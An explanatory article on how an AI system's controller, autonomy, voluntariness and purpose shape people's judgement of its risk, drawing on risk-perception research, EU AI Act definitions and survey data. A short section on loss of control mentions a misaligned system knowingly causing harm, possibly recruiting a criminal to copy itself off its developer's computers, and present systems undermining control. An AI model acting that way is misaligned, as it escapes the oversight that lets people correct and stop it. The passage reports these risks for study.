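# How control, freedom and purpose shape people's judgement of AI risk

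## What do people judge when they judge an AI system's risk?

Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Research on it grew out of disagreements between experts and lay people over the dangers of technologies such as nuclear power, and it now covers artificial intelligence (AI). Most people judge an AI system not only by its technical properties but also by who controls it, how much it may do without approval, whether the people near it can refuse it, and what it is for. These judgements matter in practice. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) expect public opinion to shape both the technology's development and the policies that govern it.

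### Perceived and estimated risk

*Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines risk perception as "a person's subjective judgement or appraisal of risk". An estimated risk, by contrast, is a figure or description that an analyst derives from data or a model. The simplest estimates combine the probability of a harm with its severity, which is also how the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, defines risk (European Commission, *Article 3*).

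A fuller formula in the glossary multiplies the probability that a hazard occurs, the probability that someone is exposed to it when it does, and the expected damage if they are. Suppose a robot topples over once in 1,000 hours, a person is within reach one time in ten when it falls, and the average injury costs 500 euros. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × 500, or five cents per hour of use.

Aven and colleagues add that no such number is the risk itself, and that analysts can always question whether a number suits the case. Some of the risk descriptions they list therefore include the strength of the knowledge behind the number. That knowledge may be limited for a new use of AI. So when a person's judgement differs from an estimate, the person may be mistaken, but the estimate may also rest on poor data or leave out something the person cares about. People can also accept a risk they judge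 to be high, as when a patient agrees to an operation they think is very dangerous.

### Controller, freedom and purpose

A mobile robot with a camera could fetch things in a home, patrol streets for the police, or carry a weapon for an army. A manufacturer could build all three versions on the same chassis with much the same software.

The controller is the person or body that decides what an AI system is for and can stop it. The controller may differ from the developer that built the system, the owner, the operator who runs it from day to day, and the regulator that supervises its use. For a leased household robot, the developer could be a robotics firm, the owner a finance company, the operator a resident, and the regulator a government agency. The resident would probably be the controller, but would share that role with the firm if the firm could disable the robot remotely.

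The AI Act divides the roles a little differently. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name; a "deployer" uses one under its own authority; market surveillance authorities supervise. People who use a system for private, non-professional purposes fall outside the definition of deployer, so a police force with a patrol robot is a deployer and a family with a helper robot is not. (The Act's "operator" is an umbrella term that takes in providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which is much wider than the everyday meaning.)

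Freedom has two senses here, each belonging to a different party. One is the system's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a human approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest level. They argue that developers can choose the level separately from the system's capability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a modest one can run unattended on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from what a system's tools enable it to do. Giving the patrol robot access to a police database lets it do more, but does not raise its autonomy as removing the officer who approves each action would. Keeping that officer's approval is called having a human in the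 loop.

The other sense is voluntariness, meaning whether the person exposed to a risk chose it and can refuse it. This can differ between two people in the same room. For example, the buyer of a household robot chose to take on its risks, but the buyer's cleaner probably did not.

Purpose is the use that the controller intends. The AI Act's "intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, as set out in its instructions and sales materials. The two can differ, most easily with a general-purpose model, which people can put to many uses, including some its developer never had in mind. A system with a narrow purpose may still be able to do many other things.

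### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An AI system can do harm through an accident, misuse or loss of control. In an accident, an error or defect causes harm that nobody intended. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose. In loss of control, the system acts against its controller's wishes and the controller cannot correct it in time.

This division is close to one from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In what they call misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Nobody has bad intent in the third group, mistakes. Their example is a system that runs a power grid, does not register that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. They treat structural risks separately,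 because these arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. The groups overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

Their definition of misuse is too narrow for questions about controllers, however. It covers only users who act against the developer's intent, so it leaves out a government that harms people with a machine built for that purpose. The wider sense, any deliberate harm by a person, includes such a government. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, a system may work as designed while a human's intent creates the danger. In that case, making the system more reliable does not protect its victims. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" differs from both definitions because it includes innocent misjudgements. A parent who leaves a toddler in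 the care of a laundry robot, for example, is not using the robot as intended, but any injury would be an accident.

Loss of control is the hardest of these to define. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify it under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which the system does not resist, but people passively cede control and have no clear way to regain it.

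Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that present systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and it treats highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern based on some early signs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is less alarmed, finding "weak plausibility", but still recommends continued monitoring. Engineers can count how often a robot falls over on a test track, but Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control. Without a settled estimate of the risk, it is hard to call public fear of it exaggerated or justified.

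### Changing one thing at a time

In the home, the robot carries laundry, waits for the resident's approval before each task, and has an off switch within reach. The most likely harm is an accident, such as tripping someone on the stairs. Its camera also makes some misuse plausible, by a jealous partner or a stranger who breaks into the account. Loss of control is very unlikely as long as the robot does nothing without approval.

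Suppose the robot now watches for intruders at night in the entrance hall of an apartment building and waits for approval before following anyone. A residents' association controls it at first, and then the police take over without changing the task or the approval step. The robot is no more likely to bump into people than before, but a false identification can now lead to an arrest rather than an awkward conversation. Police can also combine the footage with other records, which makes some kinds of misuse more damaging. However, a police force may answer to courts and complaints bodies in ways that a residents' association does not, so a change of controller can raise or lower the risk.

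If the police stay in charge but no longer have to approve the system's actions, errors reach people before anyone has checked them, and loss of control becomes a more realistic possibility. The effect on misuse is less obvious. A corrupt officer could have approved a harmful action anyway, but an honest one can no longer stop it by refusing.

Giving the tenants a second entrance without a robot doesn't change the robot's error rate. It reduces exposure, the middle term of the formula above, because anyone who is worried or has been wrongly flagged before can use the other door. Voluntariness can thus lower the real risk as well as change how it feels. People on a public street have no such alternative, and the target of an armed robot has no choice at all.

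The robot's purpose can change while everything else stays the same, and the worry changes with it. When the police send the robot into a burning building to look for survivors, the main worry is that it will fail, whereas the worry is largely that it will succeed when they send it to identify people at a demonstration.

The armed military unit differs from the household helper in nearly every respect: controller, purpose, voluntariness, probably autonomy, and hardware. It carries a weapon, so a false identification can kill. If it selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, it is an autonomous weapon. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the systems around it are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and which actions it is authorised to take. By these measures,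 losing control of a robot with permission to fire could be more severe than losing control of a laundry robot with a home internet connection and permission to open doors.

So if a survey found that people fear the military unit more than the helper, researchers could not tell which of these differences caused the greater fear.

### How researchers measure opinion

Most studies of attitudes to AI use direct questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

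Poll questions are cheap to ask and easy to report, but the results depend on the wording, the place of the question in the questionnaire and the choice of respondents. Selective reporting can also mislead readers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. The headline "Pessimists outnumber optimists two to one" would be accurate but would leave out the 43% who thought risks and benefits were about equal. Sampling is often weak too. Of 112 studies in the database Dreksler and colleagues used, only 18% drew probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

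A vignette is a short description of a concrete case, such as a police robot that follows a man home. It gives all respondents the same situation to judge. If researchers vary one detail between groups, they can attribute a difference in the groups' average answers to that detail.

A conjoint experiment extends this to several details at once. The researcher lists the attributes of a case, such as controller, autonomy and purpose, and a computer randomly picks a value for each one in every profile a respondent sees. Many conjoints show two profiles side by side and ask respondents to choose between them, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with one profile per person. In this invented example, 2,000 people each read about one robot and say whether they consider it dangerous, with 500 in each cell.

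| Controller | A person approves each action | Robot acts alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 20% say dangerous | 30% say dangerous | 10 points |
| Police | 40% say dangerous | 70% say dangerous | 30 points |

Averaged over both controllers, 50% call the robot dangerous when it acts alone and 30% when it needs approval. Such averages are usually called marginal means, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains. The 20-percentage-point difference is the average marginal component effect of autonomy. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this effect as the average change in the outcome when one attribute moves from a reference value to another, averaged over all the other attributes. Calculated the same way, the effect of police rather than household control is 55 minus 25, or 30 percentage points.

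Autonomy adds 10 points for a household robot and 30 for a police robot, so the 20-point average doesn't match the effect for either kind. The average also depends on the mix of profiles the researcher chose to show. If three quarters of the robots had been police robots, the same opinions would have produced an average effect of 25 points.

Averaging over people can also hide opposing effects. If police control makes the robot seem 20 points more dangerous to half the respondents and 20 points less dangerous to the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the controller affects everyone's judgement. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that researchers tend to read a precise estimate near zero as proof that an attribute does not matter.

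### Risk, trust, support and appropriateness

The invented respondents said whether a robot was dangerous. The same design would have measured something else if they had been asked whether they trusted the robot, supported its use or thought it appropriate. Someone may consider an armed robot extremely dangerous and support its use for that reason, if it endangers an invading army. A robot priest may strike someone as perfectly safe but inappropriate.

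Biały and colleagues observe that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although they are different concepts. The word "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper they reviewed, yet only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. They also report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI systems. When people are asked about a police robot, their answers may therefore mostly reflect their views of the police.

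Some studies do measure the outcomes separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures Americans' perceived risk, trust and support for regulation, then examines how they relate. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people who scored higher on general readiness for technology saw more benefit in AI, but their scores had no statistically clear link with perceived risk. Perceived risk is evidently not just the opposite of perceived benefit. Behaviour is also distinct from these attitudes, and Dreksler and colleagues caution that a person who supports a use of AI does not necessarily intend to use it.

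Many of the studies that vary an AI system's controller, autonomy or purpose measure support or trust but not perceived danger, so they are only indirect evidence about risk perception. For example, if support for a robot is 20 points lower when the police control it than when a household does, respondents may see the robot as more dangerous, but they may equally see less benefit in it or think the police should not have such a machine.

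## Why would the person in charge change how dangerous a machine seems?

If a residents' association hands its patrol robot over to the police, the robot's camera, software and error rate stay the same, but some people may find it more frightening and others less. Researchers who study risk perception have proposed several explanations, mostly for older hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified food. When applied to AI, these explanations are predictions, and studies of AI have tested only some of them.

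### Risks people choose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. He compared accident records with estimates of each activity's monetary value instead of asking people, assuming that long-standing behaviour reveals what they will accept. According to his main results, quoted in *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), the public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous.

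Other writers began to cite these figures almost as laws of behaviour, and Otway and Cohen tested them by refitting the curves to Starr's own data. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Lines with such different slopes cross, so no single multiple can describe the gap between them. If the gap were a thousandfold at one level of benefit, it would be about 54-fold at twice that benefit and would disappear at about five times. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100.

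They concluded that any numerical ratio is speculative, but acknowledged that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important in what people accept. Starr's data also measure acceptance rather than perceived danger.

If people tolerate more risk when they take it voluntarily, the buyer of a household robot should accept more risk from it than a passer-by would from the same model on a police patrol. The buyer's cleaner, who never chose the robot, should react more like the passer-by. On this account, changing who controls the robot matters only if it changes who can refuse it. If a robot guards the only entrance to a block of flats, tenants can't avoid it whether the residents' association or the police control it, so voluntariness gives them no reason to prefer either.

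### Dread and control

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, with several colleagues, asked people directly what they thought about hazards, which accident records cannot show. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The researchers also studied nine characteristics of the hazards, including how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded they were. Using rating scales to map many hazards in this way became known as the psychometric paradigm.

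The participants thought that most current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. They saw little systematic relation between the current risks of the 30 items and their benefits. But they would have accepted higher risks from items with greater benefits, so Starr was partly right about what people want.

The nine characteristics overlapped so much that two dimensions could summarise them. In Slovic's later work, one is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Dread better predicted which hazards people considered riskiest and most wanted governments to regulate. The overlap also casts doubt on whether voluntariness has a separate effect. Risks that people cannot refuse are often also catastrophic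 or under someone else's control, and people may dislike them mainly for those reasons.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, both of which make a technology seem more dangerous. The clearest prediction is that a patrol robot should seem more dangerous when it acts autonomously than when an officer approves each action, because nobody is in a position to stop it. Changing who is in charge matters if it changes how much control the exposed person has. A resident with an off switch within reach should be less afraid than a pedestrian facing the same machine under police command. A lethal purpose should add dread, and familiarity should reduce fear over time, whoever is in charge.

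These predictions are more reliable for differences between kinds of machine than for differences between people. Average ratings can explain why a group fears nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one tenant fears the robot in the hall and her neighbour doesn't.

### Trust in the controller

Few tenants could inspect a police robot's software, but most have a view on whether the police want the same things they do. In the 1990s, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in a situation, and rely on that trust when they lack the knowledge to assess something themselves.

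In a study of gene technology published in 2000, the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist asked 1,001 Swiss citizens how much they trusted the institutions using the technology, how they judged its risks and benefits, and whether they accepted it. Their answers fitted a model in which trust lowers perceived risk and raises perceived benefit, and these two judgements determine acceptance. In a related study, Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that trust was associated with lower perceived risk for hazards people knew little about, but not for hazards they knew well.

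This mechanism makes the most direct prediction about the controller, and it implies that people can react to the same handover in opposite ways. A tenant who believes the police share her concern for safety should find the robot less dangerous once they run it, while a tenant who expects the police to single out people like him should find it more dangerous. The controller should also matter more for an unfamiliar AI system than for a police car, because people have less other information to judge it by. The robot's purpose matters as evidence of the controller's values. A police force that sends its robot to look for survivors gives a different impression of its values from one that sends it to a demonstration.

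### Feelings about the purpose

In Siegrist's model, trust is a judgement about people. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which people use their good or bad feeling about a technology to judge both its risk and its benefit. If they like the technology, they judge the risk low and the benefit high.

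In one experiment, researchers gave some participants less time to think as they judged a list of hazards. These participants had a stronger tendency to see high benefit where they saw low risk, and low benefit where they saw high risk. In another experiment, participants read short texts about technologies such as nuclear power, each covering only the benefits or only the risks. Those who read that the benefit was high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though the text gave no information about risk.

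By this account, a robot that searches burning buildings should seem safer than an identical one that photographs demonstrators, even when people are judging only whether it might fall on someone. A robot should also seem safer when people like whoever controls it, even if they haven't thought about whether they share that person's values.

The evidence on AI only partly fits the affect heuristic. A single feeling should influence both perceived risk and perceived benefit, but in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, readiness for technology was clearly linked only to perceived benefit. Research on war has also found that people who see more risk in AI tend to support military AI more, which is the opposite of what the affect heuristic predicts.

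### Does trust come before acceptance?

A general feeling that affects judgements of risk may also affect trust. In 2005, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used British survey data on genetically modified food to compare two explanations. In Siegrist's, trust affects how much risk and benefit people perceive, which then affects whether they accept the food. In the other, people first find the food acceptable or unacceptable and adjust their other answers to match. The second explanation fitted the data better, and the link between trust and perceived risk weakened considerably once the researchers accounted for acceptability. A tenant might therefore distrust the police when it comes to robots because she already dislikes the robots, and replacing the police would do little to reassure her.

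Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that trust is only weakly related to perceived risk across many studies, with a typical correlation of about 0.3. This means trust can account for about 9% of the variation in perceived risk (0.3 squared). He suggested that many people doubt whether experts know all of a technology's effects. The controller's honesty would not settle that doubt. The point applies well to AI, because there is little evidence on whether today's systems could develop into ones their controllers cannot correct.

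One survey on AI gives Sjöberg slight support. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) used answers from 2,000 people in July 2019 to test whether perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust, knowledge and image explained acceptance of self-driving cars. It also asked respondents to imagine being taxi drivers. In their summary, the researchers single out knowledge, image, perceived risk and the taxi driver's point of view as influences, but don't mention trust. However, they were interested in trust in AI-based robot technologies, whereas the question here is about trust in whoever would operate the cars.

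Siegrist replied in a 2021 review that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked. Trust could then have a large effect where people know little, even if the average correlation is low. Changing who controls a machine could also have a strong effect even when trust correlates only weakly with perceived risk. Suppose every tenant trusts the police to about the same modest degree and trusts the residents' association much more. Among tenants asked about a police robot, trust would hardly vary, so it could hardly correlate with perceived risk. Yet handing the robot to the association might reassure all of them.

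Vignette experiments can resolve part of the dispute by assigning the controller at random, so that respondents' prior liking for robots cannot explain why one group sees more danger than the other. Trust may still not be the cause of the difference, because the word "police" also brings to mind arrests, weapons, courts and being unable to refuse. Poortinga and Pidgeon's result therefore casts doubt on trust as the explanation, but does not settle whether the controller has an effect.

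### Harm done on purpose

People seem to judge a harm as larger when they think someone meant it. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) found across a series of studies that participants rated intended harms as worse than identical unintended ones. In one experiment, described by The Huffington Post, participants read about the head of a profit-sharing company whose bad investments cost his employees part of their pay. Participants who were told he had done it deliberately considered the pay cut more harmful than those who were told it was an innocent mistake, though the employees lost the same amount. The experiment had only 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, but the effect recurred across the series. It appeared in estimates of money as well as in general ratings, and it persisted when participants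 had an incentive to be accurate. Participants' wish to blame someone statistically accounted for the effect.

It can be reasonable to fear deliberate harm more than an accident, since a person who meant it may do it again. But Ames and Fiske asked how much damage had already occurred, which doesn't depend on the culprit's future plans. *Intent to Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports their suggestion that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition, partly because intent makes the harms themselves look bigger.

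If the finding holds for AI, people should judge an injury as worse when a robot's controller ordered it than when the same robot caused it by malfunction. This would change how severe the harm seems, but not how likely. The effect could plausibly extend to harms that have not happened yet, though this is an inference. If it does, people who suspect a controller of bad intentions would expect worse injuries from the controller's robot, even if they don't think injuries are more likely.

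### Where the explanations disagree

Most of these mechanisms imply that an armed robot controlled by a hated regime will look more dangerous than a laundry robot. Researchers could distinguish between the mechanisms by using cases where their predictions differ.

Suppose a police robot injures a bystander. If an officer approved the action, the injury looks more deliberate, and the research on intent predicts that people will judge the harm to be greater. If the robot acted alone, the injury looks more like an accident that nobody was in a position to prevent, and the psychometric research predicts more dread. Requiring approval could therefore make people less worried about what a robot might do, but angrier when it injures someone.

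The effect of requiring human approval should also depend on who gives it. Approval is a safeguard when people share the controller's values, but it should reassure them much less, or not at all, when they believe the controller is malicious, because they would then see that person as the source of the danger. If controllability alone mattered, approval should reassure people somewhat in both cases, unless they count only control by someone on their side.

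A tenant may trust the police but be unable to avoid their robot. The shared-values account predicts that she will think the robot fairly safe, while Starr's work predicts that she will demand a higher standard of safety than she would for a robot she had bought. Both may be true, because the first prediction is about perceived risk and the second is about acceptance. To separate the effects of trust and voluntariness, researchers would have to independently vary who controls the robot and whether people can refuse it, then ask people how dangerous it seems as well as whether they support it.

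Theories of dread and affect make opposite predictions about a rescue robot that acts without approval. Affect theory predicts that the robot will seem less risky because its purpose feels good, while dread theory predicts that it will seem more risky because it is autonomous. Neither theory specifies how strong these effects are, so only measurement can show which is stronger.

### Differences between people

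Two people might disagree about the same robot because they differ in how much they trust its controller, or because they see danger differently in general. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the hazards that threaten the social order they favour. Someone who values authority might see a police robot as protection, while someone who values equality might see it as a tool of the powerful. If so, a person's worldview should influence how they judge many hazards, and people who fear AI should also tend to fear unrelated things.

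Rafe and colleagues looked for this pattern in a representative survey of Americans from August 2024. They used a statistical method to sort 5,255 respondents into four groups with similar answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, Concerned Pragmatists (43%), were mostly "very concerned" about bias, privacy, job losses and other risks. Another 29% were in the Extreme Alarm group, 18% were Moderate Skeptics with milder worries, and 11% were AI Ambivalent, the group most excited about AI. The Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards in their communities as more serious than the other groups did.

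Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the theory of worldviews. But they did not measure worldviews, and a generally anxious temperament or a habit of ticking the ends of scales could produce the same pattern. General alarm was also a poor guide to people's views on AI driving. The Moderate Skeptics were the most doubtful that AI drives better than humans, although the Extreme Alarm group was more alarmed overall. The researchers attribute this to distrust, but their own figures don't support that explanation. Among the Moderate Skeptics, 46% distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm group.

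Demographic and political characteristics barely predicted who belonged to which profile. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a model improves prediction, was 0.025, where zero means no improvement. Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the Extreme Alarm group. The study also reports a small effect of ideology, but it describes the ideology scale as running in opposite directions in two places, so the direction of the effect is unclear. An earlier American study by Bao and colleagues, as summarised by Rafe and colleagues, used 2020 data to sort 2,700 adults into five groups and also found few demographic differences between them.

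Conservatism is more clearly linked to seeing risk in some uses of AI than in AI as a whole. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) expected conservatives to see more risk because earlier research had found them more sensitive to threat. In their first study, 400 people recruited online read about AI's benefits and dangers and rated how risky it was. Respondents who were one standard deviation more socially conservative rated driverless cars about a fifth of a standard deviation riskier, after adjustment for age, gender, education and income. The link was smaller for medical diagnosis, and for AI in general it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

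They attributed this to the stakes. In another study they left out the warnings and randomly assigned 502 people to judge either an AI that drives a car or one that recommends music. More conservative people saw more risk in the driving AI but not in the music recommender. Because the researchers could not assign people to be conservative, something else that goes with conservatism may be responsible. They also failed to talk conservatives out of their doubts. They had 200 self-described conservatives read a case for medical AI that appealed either to purity, tradition and loyalty or to fairness and care, but support, perceived risk and trust were practically the same with either version.

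Castelo and Ward varied what the AI did, but not who controlled it. For a patrol robot, their account and value-based trust could lead to opposite predictions. A conservative who is more sensitive to threat should find a high-stakes robot more dangerous than a liberal does, but police control should make it seem safer to him if he feels that the police share his values. A study could show which effect is larger by randomly varying whether the police or a residents' association controlled the robot, and recording each respondent's politics.

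## Which institutions do people trust with AI?

If trust in the controller affects how dangerous a machine seems, it matters which controllers people trust. Pollsters usually list institutions and ask how much respondents trust each one with AI. The answers measure trust rather than perceived danger. The most detailed lists come from the United States.

### American rankings since 2018

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Each respondent rated five organisations, chosen at random from 15. The share with at least "a fair amount" of confidence was highest for university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). It was 44% for technology companies as a group, but Facebook ranked last, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it at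 all. On a separate question about managing the development and use of AI, 41% had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government.

The next ranking, Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse 2024* (2024), asked how much people trust each institution to use AI responsibly, a question closer to the role of a controller. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,132 American adults in February 2024. The military and health care organisations led with 55% each, and political organisations came last with 22%. Trust in the military and in health care was only one point lower than in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

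*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives newer figures from a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026. Each institution's net score is the percentage of people who say it can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the percentage who say it cannot. Every institution scored below zero, meaning more people said it could not be trusted than said it could.

| Institution | Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 (confidence) | Stevens Institute of Technology, 2024 (trust) | Laughlin, 2026 (net trust) |
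|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 49% | 55% | – |
| Universities | 50% | 52% | −3 (with schools) |
| Hospitals and health care | – | 55% | −1 |
| Police | – | 49% | −16 |
| AI companies | – | – | −14 |
| Technology companies | 44% | 29% (social media only) | −18 |
| Federal government | 26% (to manage AI) | 35% (civilian) | −28 |
| Political organisations | – | 22% | – |

The 2024 survey also recorded distrust, which makes a rough comparison with 2026 possible. In 2024, 49% trusted the police and 37% distrusted them, a net score of +12, while financial institutions had +5. Two years later the police had fallen behind the banks, at −16 to the banks' −7. The change in the question may explain some of the general drop, but it less obviously explains why the police fell further than the banks. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May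 2026, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. Laughlin's list doesn't include the armed forces, so it can't be used to tell whether they kept their lead.

The only positive scores in 2026 went to the respondents themselves (+16), their family (+7) and their friends (+5). This trust doesn't extend to individuals in general, since 78% of respondents in 2024 thought individuals were likely to misuse AI. People who buy a household robot are therefore likely to trust its controller, because they control it themselves, but their cleaners have less reason to trust them.

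### Trust in the institution or in its AI?

Few respondents can know how well the army or a hospital uses AI, so they may be reporting what they already think of soldiers and doctors. Zhang and Dafoe suspected this because their ranking resembled general attitudes to public institutions. In a 2016 survey they cite, an overwhelming majority of Americans had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. Local News Matters points out that the 2024 ranking also resembles Gallup's figures on confidence in institutions.

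Facebook's low score also seems to have come from its general reputation. Zhang and Dafoe ran their survey shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' data without permission. But Facebook had already done much worse than the other organisations in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal became prominent.

But existing trust can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, 55% of Americans trusted the military with AI and 49% trusted the police, yet only about a third thought AI should play a larger role in either field. A person may trust the army to use AI carefully and still want the army to use it less. General feelings about AI also carry over from one use to another. In a March poll by CBS News (2026), people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose the military using it for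 analysis.

A poll's wording can make people think of either the institution or the activity. Hollywood had a net score of −27 on Laughlin's list, almost as low as the federal government. When YouGov asked Americans whether they trusted AI in various industries, leisure and entertainment did best, with 31% trusting it and 31% distrusting it. Hollywood is only part of that industry, and the polls differ in other ways, but people may well distrust film studios and still see little harm in AI that recommends films.

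Researchers could separate the two kinds of trust by asking about the same job with and without AI. In an invented example, 60% of tenants trust police officers to guard their entrance hall, but 40% trust the police to guard it with a robot. For the residents' association, 50% trust it to use a human guard and 45% trust it to use a robot.

| Who guards the hall | Human guard | Robot | Loss of trust |
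|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Residents' association | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The tenants trust the police more than the association when the guard is human, but the police are 5 points behind when it is a robot. Readers of a poll about robots alone would see only the second result and might conclude that the tenants distrust the police. The three American rankings have no equivalent of the human-guard column, so they cannot show how much of an institution's score is due to AI.

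### Does trust in government carry over to its AI?

People who trust something familiar can come to trust something less familiar that they connect with it. Psychologists call this trust transfer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, applied the idea to public services in China. A citizen who cannot check an algorithm that screens benefit claims may trust it because she trusts the agency that uses it.

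Most of the study's respondents were simulated by a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which answered as 936 invented citizens. The researchers set the strength of the links between trust, risk and use in advance, as parameters of the simulation. The simulated link between trust in government and trust in its AI is therefore an assumption and can't be evidence that the link exists.

The human evidence comes from a pilot with 182 students of public administration and related subjects. They rated their trust in the institution, the risk they saw in the AI service, their trust in the service and their willingness to use it. Among students who saw the same level of risk, those one standard deviation higher in institutional trust were 0.357 standard deviations higher in trust in the service. Students who trusted the institution more also saw less risk (−0.240), and those who saw less risk trusted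 the service more (−0.513). Multiplying these last two figures gives an indirect link, through perceived risk, of 0.123. Adding the direct link of 0.357 gives a total of 0.48, so institutional trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in trust in the service (0.48 squared).

The link is moderate, and part of it may come from the questionnaire. Wang and Zhu's definition of trust in the service includes a belief that it will "remain institutionally governable", which is partly a judgement about the institution. A general tendency to trust could also raise both scores. And students preparing for or already in public administration careers may connect an agency with its software more readily than other citizens.

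In the study's experiment, each student read about a public service with low, medium or high stakes, provided by a human official, a government chatbot or a fully automated decision system. Trust was lowest for the fully automated system when the stakes were high, at 3.67 on a seven-point scale, and so was willingness to use it, at 3.41. Willingness was highest, at 5.40, for low-stakes help from a government chatbot. Each group had only 18 to 21 students, so the exact values are uncertain. The experiment did not compare government with other operators, but confidence in government did not make all of its AI equally acceptable.

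### Changing only the operator

A vignette experiment to test the effect of the operator would tell half the tenants that the police run the robot in the hall and the other half that the residents' association runs it. The robot's task, camera, error rate and approval step would be the same in both versions.

Zhang and Dafoe chose at random which organisations each person rated, so the scores don't differ because, say, mostly admirers of the military rated it. But they did not describe a particular AI system. A respondent may have imagined a drone when rating the military and a medical scanner when rating a university, in which case the difference between the scores would partly reflect views of drones and scanners.

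None of the other surveys described here isolates the effect of who operates the AI system either. Experiments that do so are probably rare, since survey experiments of any kind were a small minority in the review by Biały and colleagues, and many of those probably varied something else. The evidence that people care who operates an AI system therefore comes largely from rankings and from research on older technologies.

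The word "police" may affect tenants' judgements for reasons other than trust. For example, they may assume that the footage will go into a criminal database. To prevent this, researchers could tell tenants what happens to the footage under each operator. If tenants still judged one operator's robot more dangerous, the gap would be more likely to reflect trust. Researchers could also ask beforehand how much each tenant trusts the police and the association. If existing trust causes the gap, it should be largest among tenants who trust one far more than the other, and close to zero among those who trust both equally.

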